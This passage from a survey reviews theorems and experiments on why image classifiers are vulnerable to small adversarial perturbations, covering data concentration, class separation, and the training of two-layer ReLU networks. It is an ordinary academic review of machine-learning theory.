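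The smoothness assumption is hard to combine with classes that are far apart. As the vector moves from one class to another, the image must either pass through intermediate pictures or jump across the gap, and a generator that jumps isn't smooth. If the classes are 2r apart, only a perturbation at least 2r long can take one generated image to another that a perfect classifier labels differently. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images.

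Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assumed only that the distribution is concentrated, meaning that its concentration function α(b) is small. They proved that if a model's test error exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs are within distance b of an error.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose at most half of all inputs are within b of an error. The remaining inputs hold at least half of the probability, so by the definition of α, at most α(b) of the distribution lies more than b away from them. The errors have a probability above α(b), so at least one error is within b of a remaining input. This is a contradiction, because the remaining inputs are all more than b from any error. More than half of all inputs are therefore within b of an error, and all but at most α(b₂) of the distribution is within b + b₂ of one. On the sphere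 in 500 dimensions, where α(0.1) is about 1.3%, a model with a test error of 2% has an error within 0.1 of more than half of its inputs and within 0.2 of at least 98.7% of them.

This covers many more distributions than the sphere. If the coordinates are independent, whatever their individual distributions, an attacker can raise a 1% error rate to 99% by changing about 170 of 3,072 values. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether image distributions are concentrated to later work. Their theorem also applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

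Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a theorem that assumes nothing about the data, so every possible digital image of a given size counts equally, however unlikely it is. For any class that contains at most half of all possible 224 × 224 colour images, changing at most 778 of the 150,528 values is enough to move all but 0.07% of its images out of the class. This holds even for a person who labels pictures on a screen. However, nearly all possible images look like static, and most of the images that a person would call a cat are cats under so much static that a little more would hide them. Ordinary photographs of cats are a negligible fraction of the images counted, so the theorem doesn't limit robustness on photographs.

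### Enlarging images by repeating pixels

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension with a thought experiment in which they replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of coordinates by b² but adds no information to the pictures. They proved that the best possible robustness stays exactly the same once distances are multiplied by b.

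The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other:

- To classify a small image, enlarge it and use a classifier for large images. A perturbation of length ε becomes one of length bε.
- To classify a large image, average each block and use a classifier for small images. A perturbation of length bε becomes one of length at most ε.

If every classifier for one image size is vulnerable, so is every classifier for the other size, at the rescaled distance. A large image is also b times as long as the small one, so the perturbation stays the same relative to the image. The cube theorem gives no stronger limit for the larger images because U grows fast enough to cancel the gain from the longer perturbation.

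With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to fool than a network for the originals. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a network roughly doubled when the digits grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The ordinary networks' weakness on large digits therefore came from their training.

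Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the number of coordinates doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 classes are more complex and more spread out, which makes U smaller and lowers the limit itself. The experiment can't confirm that the limit is lower, because CIFAR-10 may simply be harder to learn.

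### Localised classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what a distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer uses localised classes. A class is localised at rate a if all but a share b of its probability lies in a region of volume at most C · exp(−ad), for a constant C.

They prove that, for inputs in a ball of radius 1, if some classifier has a robust error of at most b at L2 size ε, then at least one class is localised at rate ε. If the classes are equally common, every class is localised, though a larger share of its probability can lie outside the region.

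Let A be the region that the classifier gives to a class, and let A′ be the part of A more than ε from its edge. The robustly classified inputs of the class lie in A′. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of A′ gives a set that still fits inside A, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of such a sum from below, gives

Vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(A′)^(1/d) + ε · Vol(unit ball)^(1/d)

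The unit ball is at least as large as A, so Vol(A′) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · Vol(A), which is at most exp(−εd) · Vol(A). With 3,072 coordinates and ε = 0.05, the interior A′ contains less than 10⁻⁶⁸ of the volume of A. Nearly all of the volume that a classifier assigns to a class is therefore close to the boundary, and inputs can be safe only if they lie in the tiny interior.

The proof also assumes that all data lie at least ε from the surface of the ball. This assumption alone confines every class to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has a tiny share of the total volume. The informative part of the theorem is therefore the comparison with A, the region that the classifier assigns to the class.

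Pal and colleagues prove that localisation is enough for robustness if the classes are also far enough apart. Without that separation, two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Suppose each class has at least 1 − b of its probability in its own region and at most c within 2ε of another class's region. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most b + c. It assigns each class its region plus a margin of ε, except for points that the margins of other classes also cover.

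They use this to construct an example on the sphere where the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no limit. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, and its density rises without bound towards P, so V is infinite. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In high dimension, nearly all of class 2 is close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. A boundary 0.8 from P therefore keeps all of class 1 and almost all of class 2 correctly classified under perturbations of up to 0.7.

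This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, since those apply to classes that are spread out enough. It also gives no general method for finding the robust classifier. Pal and colleagues built a robust classifier for data close to a few flat, low-dimensional subspaces. On MNIST, its robustness guarantees covered some perturbations that those from randomised smoothing couldn't.

### Distances between image classes

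We don't know which regions real image classes occupy, but we can measure the distances between the images we have. Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The table lists the L-infinity distance between each pair. A robust classifier for these images can exist if the closest pair is more than twice the perturbation size apart.

| Dataset | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual perturbation |
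|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures leave out a few faulty training images. For house numbers, these were three of 73,257, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024) later found similar gaps in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It reports them for several measures of distance and for the features that trained networks compute from the images.

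Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these datasets. They attribute the losses seen in practice to training methods that either let the network's output change too sharply near the data or generalise poorly from the training set. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy when added to two robust training methods.

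The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference between their corresponding values, so two CIFAR-10 images are closer than 0.212 only if they differ by less than that in all 3,072 values. Unrelated photographs are rarely that similar in every value, whatever they show. A larger sample could also contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample doesn't show what the full distribution looks like, but argue that closer pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

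Separation also helps little in finding the robust classifier. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class yet closer to one of them than to the known images of its own class, so copying the label of the nearest training image misclassifies it. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), CIFAR-10 networks were most accurate overall when trained with perturbations less than a fifth of the size that the separation would allow.

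### Concentration in image datasets

Whether image data are concentrated is a separate question from whether the classes are far apart. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) describes the first general method for estimating concentration from samples. The method looks for a set of images that has at least a given probability and as few images as possible within ε of it. A model that misclassified exactly that set would have the lowest robust error possible for its test error. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this minimum was usually far below the robust error of the best trained models.

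For CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255 per coordinate, the best set found by the first method gave a robust error of 18.1%. The half-space search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) later found one with 6.3%. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out an accuracy of 93.7% under attack, which is close to what the assumed test error alone would allow. The paper concludes that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets.

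A set found this way may not resemble the errors that any network would make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore requires the error set to consist largely of images with uncertain labels, on which trained classifiers tend to fail. This requirement lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in every setting tested, whereas concentration alone allowed about 90% in a comparable setting. The requirement describes the errors that current models make, so the lower limit need not apply to a model that errs on other images.

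### The same pictures at several resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are small, and enlarging them adds no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took large pictures and shrank them instead, so that the content stayed the same while the number of coordinates changed. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
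- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They first estimated how localised the classes are. For each class they found the directions in which its images vary, built the smallest box along those directions that contained every image, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

The box has an average side length (a geometric mean) of exp(−λ), compared with 1 for the whole pixel cube.

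| Dataset | Average class, 32 × 32 | Average class, 96 × 96 | All classes together, 32 × 32 | All classes together, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For an average VegSeed class, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 × 96. Most of this localisation is common to the whole dataset. At 96 × 96, the box around all of VegSeed already has λ = 2.31. This shared localisation probably reflects properties of all photographs, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and does not indicate whether the classes are far apart.

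These estimates make the cube theorem empty. A class inside a box with volume exp(−λd) must have a U of at least exp(λd). Write γ for the mean squared change per coordinate, so that ε² = γd. The theorem then limits the safe share to

exp(−d(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(γd))

at best, which is below 1 only if γ is at least about λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 × 32 pixels, that is a mean squared change of 0.25. A perturbation that large can turn any picture into plain grey. Successful attacks typically need between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

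A serious weakness of the volume estimates is that they depend on artificially altered photographs. A VegSeed class has 300 photographs, which vary in at most 299 directions, so the box around them has no volume in 3,072 or 27,648 dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. The width of the box in all the remaining directions depends on these alterations. More real photographs would probably widen the box, but a box also overestimates the volume of a class with a curved or irregular shape.

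The exact values of λ, and how fast they grow with resolution, are therefore unreliable, but the conclusion about the theorem doesn't depend on them. At 32 × 32 pixels and γ = 10⁻⁴, the bound would become informative only if λ were below about 0.0007, less than a thousandth of the VegSeed estimate. For that, the class would have to fill a box with an average side of 0.9993, and no class of recognisable pictures comes close to doing so.

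After proving the theorem, they tested trained networks. They combined four network designs with four kinds of protection: none, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input. They used separate networks for images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and tested 192 networks in total. For each network, they found the mean squared change that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

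This change shrank as the resolution rose. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, it was smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 32 combinations of network design and protection. The table shows the most robust network at each resolution, with the L2 length of the same perturbation, √(γd), in brackets.

| Pixels per side | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 × 10⁻⁵ (2.9) | 32 × 10⁻⁵ (2.0) | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ (0.9) |
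| 128 | 10 × 10⁻⁵ (2.2) | 15 × 10⁻⁵ (2.7) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ (1.4) |
| 256 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ (3.8) | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ (4.1) | 0.65 × 10⁻⁵ (1.1) |
| 400 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ (4.6) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ (5.2) | 0.33 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3) |

As picture size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB, but the L2 length of the perturbation grew on all three. The L2 length of the picture grew 6.25 times, so the perturbation became shorter relative to the picture. If the larger pictures had only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the best possible L2 length of the perturbation would also have grown 6.25 times, and the mean squared change would have stayed constant.

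The L2 length falls only if the mean squared change drops by more than a factor of 39, as it did for some networks on ResynthDB. The length fell from 0.30 to 0.20 for an ordinary MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, and from 0.93 to 0.32 for an adversarially trained one. Telling image generators apart may depend on faint traces that survive only at high resolution. A network that uses these traces resembles the linear classifier with thousands of weak features, where a small shift in each feature is enough to cause an error.

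Attackers who want one particular wrong label face a similar trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case and found that the extra L2 length needed depends on the share of the cube that the classifier gives to the target class. For a share of one tenth, it is about 0.86, however many coordinates there are. The extension implies nothing about real images, for the same reason as the original theorem. It also requires every class to keep a fixed share of the cube, but most of the cube is static, and training does nothing to divide the static evenly among the classes. In the experiments, choosing the target multiplied the mean squared change by 3.8 on VegSeed at 64 pixels and by 2.3 at 400. On ResynthDB, the factor was higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

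They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. One of their designs uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder that resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so the encoder always received the same number of coordinates. The mean squared change needed to fool the unprotected version on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5. The size of the encoder's input can't explain that drop, but the finer detail in the pictures and the attacker's greater freedom to alter that detail might.

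The averaging argument for enlarged digits also shows that a classifier can avoid the fall. Suppose a classifier for 256-pixel pictures first averages each 4 × 4 block and then uses the best VegSeed network for 64-pixel pictures. That network would receive nearly the same images as before, and averaging can't increase the mean squared change. Fooling the combined classifier would therefore take a mean squared change of about 67 × 10⁻⁵, nine times the change that fooled the most robust network trained at 256 pixels. However, networks trained on small pictures were typically less accurate without an attack.

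## Two-layer networks with random and with trained weights

As far as anyone has measured, the distribution of photographs leaves room for a robust classifier, yet trained networks fail under tiny perturbations. The cause could be the architecture, the training method or both. Most proofs on this question concern two-layer networks, which have a single layer of hidden neurons. Such a network computes the score

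f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x)

and answers with its sign. Here m is the width (the number of hidden neurons), wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight, and ψ is the activation function, usually ReLU.

### Why one gradient step is enough

Training starts from random weights. Suppose every incoming weight is a Gaussian draw with variance 1/d, every outgoing weight is +1 or −1 at random, and the input has length √d, so that its coordinates are around 1 in size. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one short step along the gradient flips the answer of nearly every such network. (A random network has no right answers, so an adversarial example here is a change of prediction.)

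Their proof compares the size of the score with the size of its gradient:

1. Each wⱼ·x is a standard normal number, whatever d is. The score adds up m such terms with random signs and divides by √m, so its standard deviation is also a constant, 0.71 for ReLU.
2. The gradient is (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ ψ′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ. About half of the neurons are active, and each contributes a random vector of length about 1. After the division by √m, the total has length 0.71.
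3. The gradient barely changes over a step of length 1. A step in a fixed direction shifts a neuron's input by about 1/√d, so the only neurons that switch on or off are those whose input was already that close to zero. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.6% of them.

The score therefore changes almost linearly along the step and crosses zero at a distance of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Across random networks, this distance behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, with a median of 0.67 and a value below 2 for 95% of networks. An input with as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image has length 55.4, so the median distance is 1.2% of the input's length. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it is 0.17%.

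A random linear classifier gives the same distances, because any given input is nearly at right angles to a random weight vector. The proof shows that a wide random network is close enough to linear over short distances to have the same weakness. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation, at least for untrained networks.

Bubeck and colleagues also tested networks of many sizes. Once the dimension and the width both exceeded 50, a gradient step within their search range flipped all 10,000 samples, and the step needed was about the same at every network size. For ReLU networks, the direction Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ would work as well as the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so the same one can flip most inputs.

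### Conditions on width and depth

The third step of the argument is the hard one to prove, because the gradient direction depends on the same random weights as the network. Most of the proofs handle this dependence by showing that the gradient is stable in every direction at once, which is where the theorems' conditions on width come from.

Daniely and Schacham proved the first such result for L2 perturbations in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Because each layer in their networks is much narrower than the one before, few neurons can switch off within a short distance of the input. The gradient therefore can't vanish there, and following it downhill in very small steps must flip the answer. Shamir and colleagues had earlier shown that changing only a few coordinates is enough to flip the answer, but they put no limit on the size of each change, so the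 altered input could fall outside the legal range.

Bubeck and colleagues then extended the result to two-layer networks with more neurons than input coordinates. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended it to any fixed number of layers. Both results still required the width to be less than exponential in d, so they left open whether extremely wide networks are safer.

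Montanari and Wu (2023) showed in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* that two-layer networks with random weights have adversarial examples, even in the infinitely wide limit, where the network becomes a Gaussian process. Their proof requires the score to be nearly linear only along the gradient. At a given x, the neurons' activity depends on the weights only through the inputs wⱼ·x. Once those are known, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to x still has its original Gaussian distribution, so they could calculate directly how a step along the gradient changes the score.

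Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, apply the same weights at every position of the input. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, replaced the gradient argument with a geometric one. The input is a list of positions with several channels each, and the argument rotates the channels of every position in the same way. A random first layer is equally likely to be any rotated version of itself, so the input can be treated as a random choice among its rotated copies. If the activation is odd, meaning ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), the network gives x and −x opposite labels, and each label covers half of the copies. By the isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly every copy is then close to a copy with the other label. The proof doesn't show how to find that nearby copy. Daniely also gives a version for ReLU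 networks of fixed depth.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%, at a distance of order ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of coordinates. Their result requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

| Result | Networks | Condition on width |
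|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | Less than exponential in d |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | Between about d·log²d and exp(d^0.24) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | Any width that grows with d |
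| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU, fixed depth | Channels grow faster than the logarithm of the input size |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | Channels at least of the order of that logarithm, without growing too much from layer to layer |

Both convolutional results require many channels at each position of the input. A colour photograph has only three, so neither theorem is useful for ordinary images, although the phenomenon may well occur there.

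The distance that Bartlett and colleagues can guarantee grows by a constant factor with every layer, and they prove that the result fails for extremely deep networks. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. By their formula, inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. With at least d³ layers of suitable width, which is 29 billion layers for CIFAR-10 images, the network gives every input the same answer with at least 90% probability. No perturbation can change that answer, but the network is useless as a classifier.

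### Networks that stay near their initial weights

Training could in principle remove the weakness, but very wide networks can learn while hardly changing any individual weight. This regime is called lazy training, and much of the theory of why gradient descent succeeds on neural networks relies on it.

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that networks in this regime remain vulnerable. Their result covers every two-layer ReLU network in which each neuron's incoming weights stay within C/√m of their random starting values, for a constant C. With high probability over the starting weights, all of these networks have a robust error of at least 90% against perturbations of L2 size of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any distribution of inputs on the sphere.

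Each of the m neurons can change the score by at most (1/√m) · (C/√m), so together they change it by at most C, and the score stays of constant order. Only about √m of the neurons can switch on or off at a given input, so the gradient keeps most of its initial length. The argument doesn't depend on how the weights moved, so adversarial training can't help unless it moves them out of the region.

The theorem requires the width m to lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). At d = 3,072, the lower limit is about 230 million neurons. If the constant is 1, the upper limit is about 960, and no width satisfies both limits until d reaches roughly 3 million. These limits come from the proof technique, and the effect appears in much smaller networks. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply at perturbations of the predicted order, but recovered as they let the weights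 move further from their initial values. This suggests that the weakness is specific to lazy training and need not persist in networks whose weights change a lot.

Daniely and Schacham had earlier trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using MNIST images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. Random weights alone can't explain this result, because training had changed the weights.

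### Margins in the weights and margins in the inputs

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied what training does in the long run. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual logistic loss, the loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the network has classified every training example correctly. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe the direction in which they grow. It satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, known as the KKT conditions, of the problem

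minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ lists all the weights and biases, and a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its input. This is called margin maximisation. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. A two-layer network has many ways to produce the same scores, and the cheapest can be fragile.

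A simple training set has d inputs, each √d times a different coordinate vector, with half in each class. Two networks each have one neuron per input, with an outgoing weight equal to that input's label (the factor 1/√m is dropped here). In the robust network, neuron j has incoming weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. In the fragile network, it has incoming weights xⱼ/d and no bias.

Both networks give every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1. In the robust network, the bias holds all the neurons that belong to other examples well below zero. No perturbation shorter than √d/2 can activate any of them or reverse the sign of the score, and at d = 3,072 that distance is 27.7. In the fragile network, the other neurons have an input of exactly 0, so the smallest push activates them. To change a positive example into a negative one, add

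z = (4/d) · (sum of all negative examples)

This raises the input of each of the d/2 negative neurons by 4/d. Together, these neurons lower the score by 2, from +1 to −1. The length of z is 2√2, or about 2.8, in any number of dimensions.

The fragile network has a much smaller ½‖θ‖² than the robust one. We can multiply a neuron's outgoing weight by any positive constant and divide its incoming weights and bias by the same constant without changing its contribution to the network's output. With the scaling that minimises ½‖θ‖², each neuron adds about 1 in the robust network, almost all of it because of the bias, and 1/√d, or 0.018, in the fragile one. Margin maximisation therefore penalises the biases that make the first network robust.

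The general theorem concerns n training examples of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. If r is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, it requires

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(r + 1))

and a constant share of examples in each class. Every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions is then vulnerable to the perturbation

z = η · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

for some positive η. Subtracting z from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, reverses the answer. Its length is at most of order √(d/n), whereas a network with at least n hidden neurons can withstand perturbations of order √d around all the training examples.

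The vector z works because, under the KKT conditions, each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training examples. For neurons with a positive output weight ("positive neurons"), positive examples enter the sum with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign. For negative neurons, the signs are reversed. Since the examples are nearly at right angles, z has a positive inner product with the incoming weights of every positive neuron and a negative one with those of every negative neuron. Subtracting z from a positive example therefore can't increase the output of the positive neurons. The negative neurons may be inactive at first, so the proof splits the perturbation in two. The first part raises all of their inputs to at least 0, and the second increases their output enough to lower the score by 2. This is enough to change the predicted class because all training examples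 have a score of exactly ±1 under these conditions.

The perturbation depends only on the training data. It works for networks of any width and with any starting weights, provided that gradient flow drives the loss to zero. It also explains why one perturbation can fool a real network on many inputs and often fools other networks too.

For random inputs in 3,072 dimensions, the limit on n allows only about eight training examples, although a corollary applies the limit only to the examples with the lowest margin. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger training sets, with between √d and d^1.5 random examples in up to 1,000 dimensions. They trained each network until its loss was below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples then had nearly the lowest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons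 made almost no difference. The theorem and experiments concern the training examples themselves, and the labels in the experiments were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would generalise to new examples.

### Networks that average over clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies data that form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another, with each cluster belonging to one of two classes. Any two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow converges to on such data has a low test error, even with far more parameters than training examples. But small perturbations to its inputs make it misclassify them, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

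A simplified example shows how both can be true. Take 400 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 200 in each class, with centres μ₁, …, μ₄₀₀ of length √d that are exactly at right angles. An input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 per coordinate. One neuron adds up the centres of the positive class and another those of the negative class:

f(x) = ReLU(u₊·x) − ReLU(u₋·x), where u₊ = (1/d) · Σ μ over positive clusters, and u₋ likewise

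At a positive centre, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The noise shifts each neuron's input by about 0.13, so the test error is about 1 in 70 million. An attacker can move the input away from all 200 positive centres and towards all 200 negative ones at once. The score then reaches zero at a distance of √(d/K), where K is the number of clusters. This distance is 2.8 here, less than 5% of the length of a typical input.

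A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases keeps the right sign at every centre for perturbations of up to 27.7, ten times the limit for the averaging network. Its ½‖θ‖² is about 400, compared with 0.5 for the averaging network. The difference in robustness grows with the number of clusters. With only two clusters, the averaging network's boundary lies halfway between the centres, so no classifier could tolerate larger perturbations at both.

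Small shifts add up here as they did with the 10,000 weak features, but these classes are far enough apart to allow robustness. The closest centres of opposite classes are 78 apart, so the network's sensitivity comes from the solution that training tends to find.

### Directions in which the data never vary

Attacks on images often move almost at right angles to the data, as Stutz and colleagues found with their artificial letters. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) traced such perturbations to weights that training never changes. They assumed that all the data lie on a linear subspace with d − ℓ dimensions and that training adjusts only the incoming weights.

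Every gradient update to a neuron's incoming weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies inside the subspace. The part of the weights that points out of the subspace keeps its random initial value forever. It has no effect on the training data, but it responds as soon as an input leaves the subspace. With high probability, the gradient at right angles to the data has length at least

√( (share of neurons active) · ℓ / (2d) )

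In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation in the images. If the images lay entirely in those directions and half of the neurons were active, the gradient would have a length of at least 0.49. Scores stay low after training because the logistic loss almost stops changing once they reach a modest size, so a gradient of this length suggests that a short perturbation is enough to cause an error.

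To prove that one exists, Melamed and colleagues constructed it. Let ŵⱼ be the part of neuron j's incoming weights outside the subspace. For an input with a positive score, the perturbation is a multiple of

Σ ŵⱼ over neurons with aⱼ < 0, minus Σ ŵⱼ over neurons with aⱼ > 0

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term. The neurons that lower the score become more active, and those that raise it become less active. Reversing the direction raises a negative score, so the same line through any input on the subspace leads to a change of answer. Unlike the averaging attack, this one doesn't bring the input closer to the other class.

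The construction must keep the neurons' responses separate, so it needs far more unused directions than neurons. In the CIFAR-10 example, the theorem covers networks with at most eight neurons. Its constants are also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push against the current answer, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 45 times the score, which is large compared with an input of length 55. The result explains where the vulnerability comes from better than it predicts distances in real networks.

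It also suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights, since the gradient outside the subspace is proportional to their initial size. Reducing the initial standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) reduces this gradient to at most 1/√d, so a perturbation has to be comparable in size to the input. The other is an L2 penalty on the weights, which shrinks their component outside the subspace by a constant factor at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.0005, reaching the same level in 3,072 dimensions takes about 87,000 steps.

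Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST images reduced to 32 directions. Attacks that left the subspace needed longer perturbations, but attacks within it were almost unaffected. Small initial weights therefore don't prevent averaging over clusters, which happens inside the subspace. The flat subspace is only an approximation for real images, which also vary a little in the remaining directions, so training adjusts the weights in those directions somewhat.

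### When training does find a robust network

Averaging over clusters is not inevitable, and several results avoid it by changing one assumption. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and changed the activation function, raising the output of each ReLU to a power p. Early in training, a neuron turns roughly towards the direction that gives the largest total output over its own class. For 200 centres at right angles, compare a unit vector that points at one centre with one that points at their average:

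| Power p | Total for one centre | Total for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 |

An ordinary ReLU strongly favours the average over a single centre, while any power p above 2 favours a single centre, so each neuron specialises in one cluster. In the example with 400 clusters, a network with p = 3 and one neuron per cluster changes its prediction only at a distance of 39 from a centre. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can achieve a larger distance for every centre.

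The 2024 argument was based on the early phase of training. Min and Vidal proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025) that gradient flow with such an activation reaches a classifier with the best possible L2 robustness on Gaussian clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other. Training needs no adversarial examples. The proof relies on the match between the activation and the shape of the data, and nobody has shown that photographs have that shape.

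Changing the labels also makes the network more robust. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network arrives at the averaging solution for clusters like these. They then trained a network to predict the cluster instead of the class. A neuron that adds up 200 centres can't distinguish those clusters, so the network has to learn each centre separately. Merging its predictions into two classes gives the best possible robustness in their setting. This requires knowing and labelling the clusters, which is easy when the class "animal" consists of cats, dogs and horses, but not when the clusters within a class have no names.

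Kumano changed the training objective to a loss that includes the worst perturbation of each input. The transformers in that work have only linear layers, and in one theorem training adjusts just the last layer's parameters. The loss is convex in those parameters, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and gradient flow approaches the most robust classifier for Gaussian classes as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. Adversarial training can therefore reach the optimum in a very simple model, but the result doesn't cover the hidden neurons that cause the problem in ReLU networks.

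Even when training leads toward a robust solution, it may take impractically long to reach it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a ReLU network with two hidden neurons and fixed outgoing weights, which is small enough that gradient flow leads to a robust network. It proves that ordinary gradient descent approaches the robust margin slowly, the first such proof for a non-linear network. In linear classifiers, the shortfall from the widest margin is known to shrink only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

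## Models that fit noisy labels exactly

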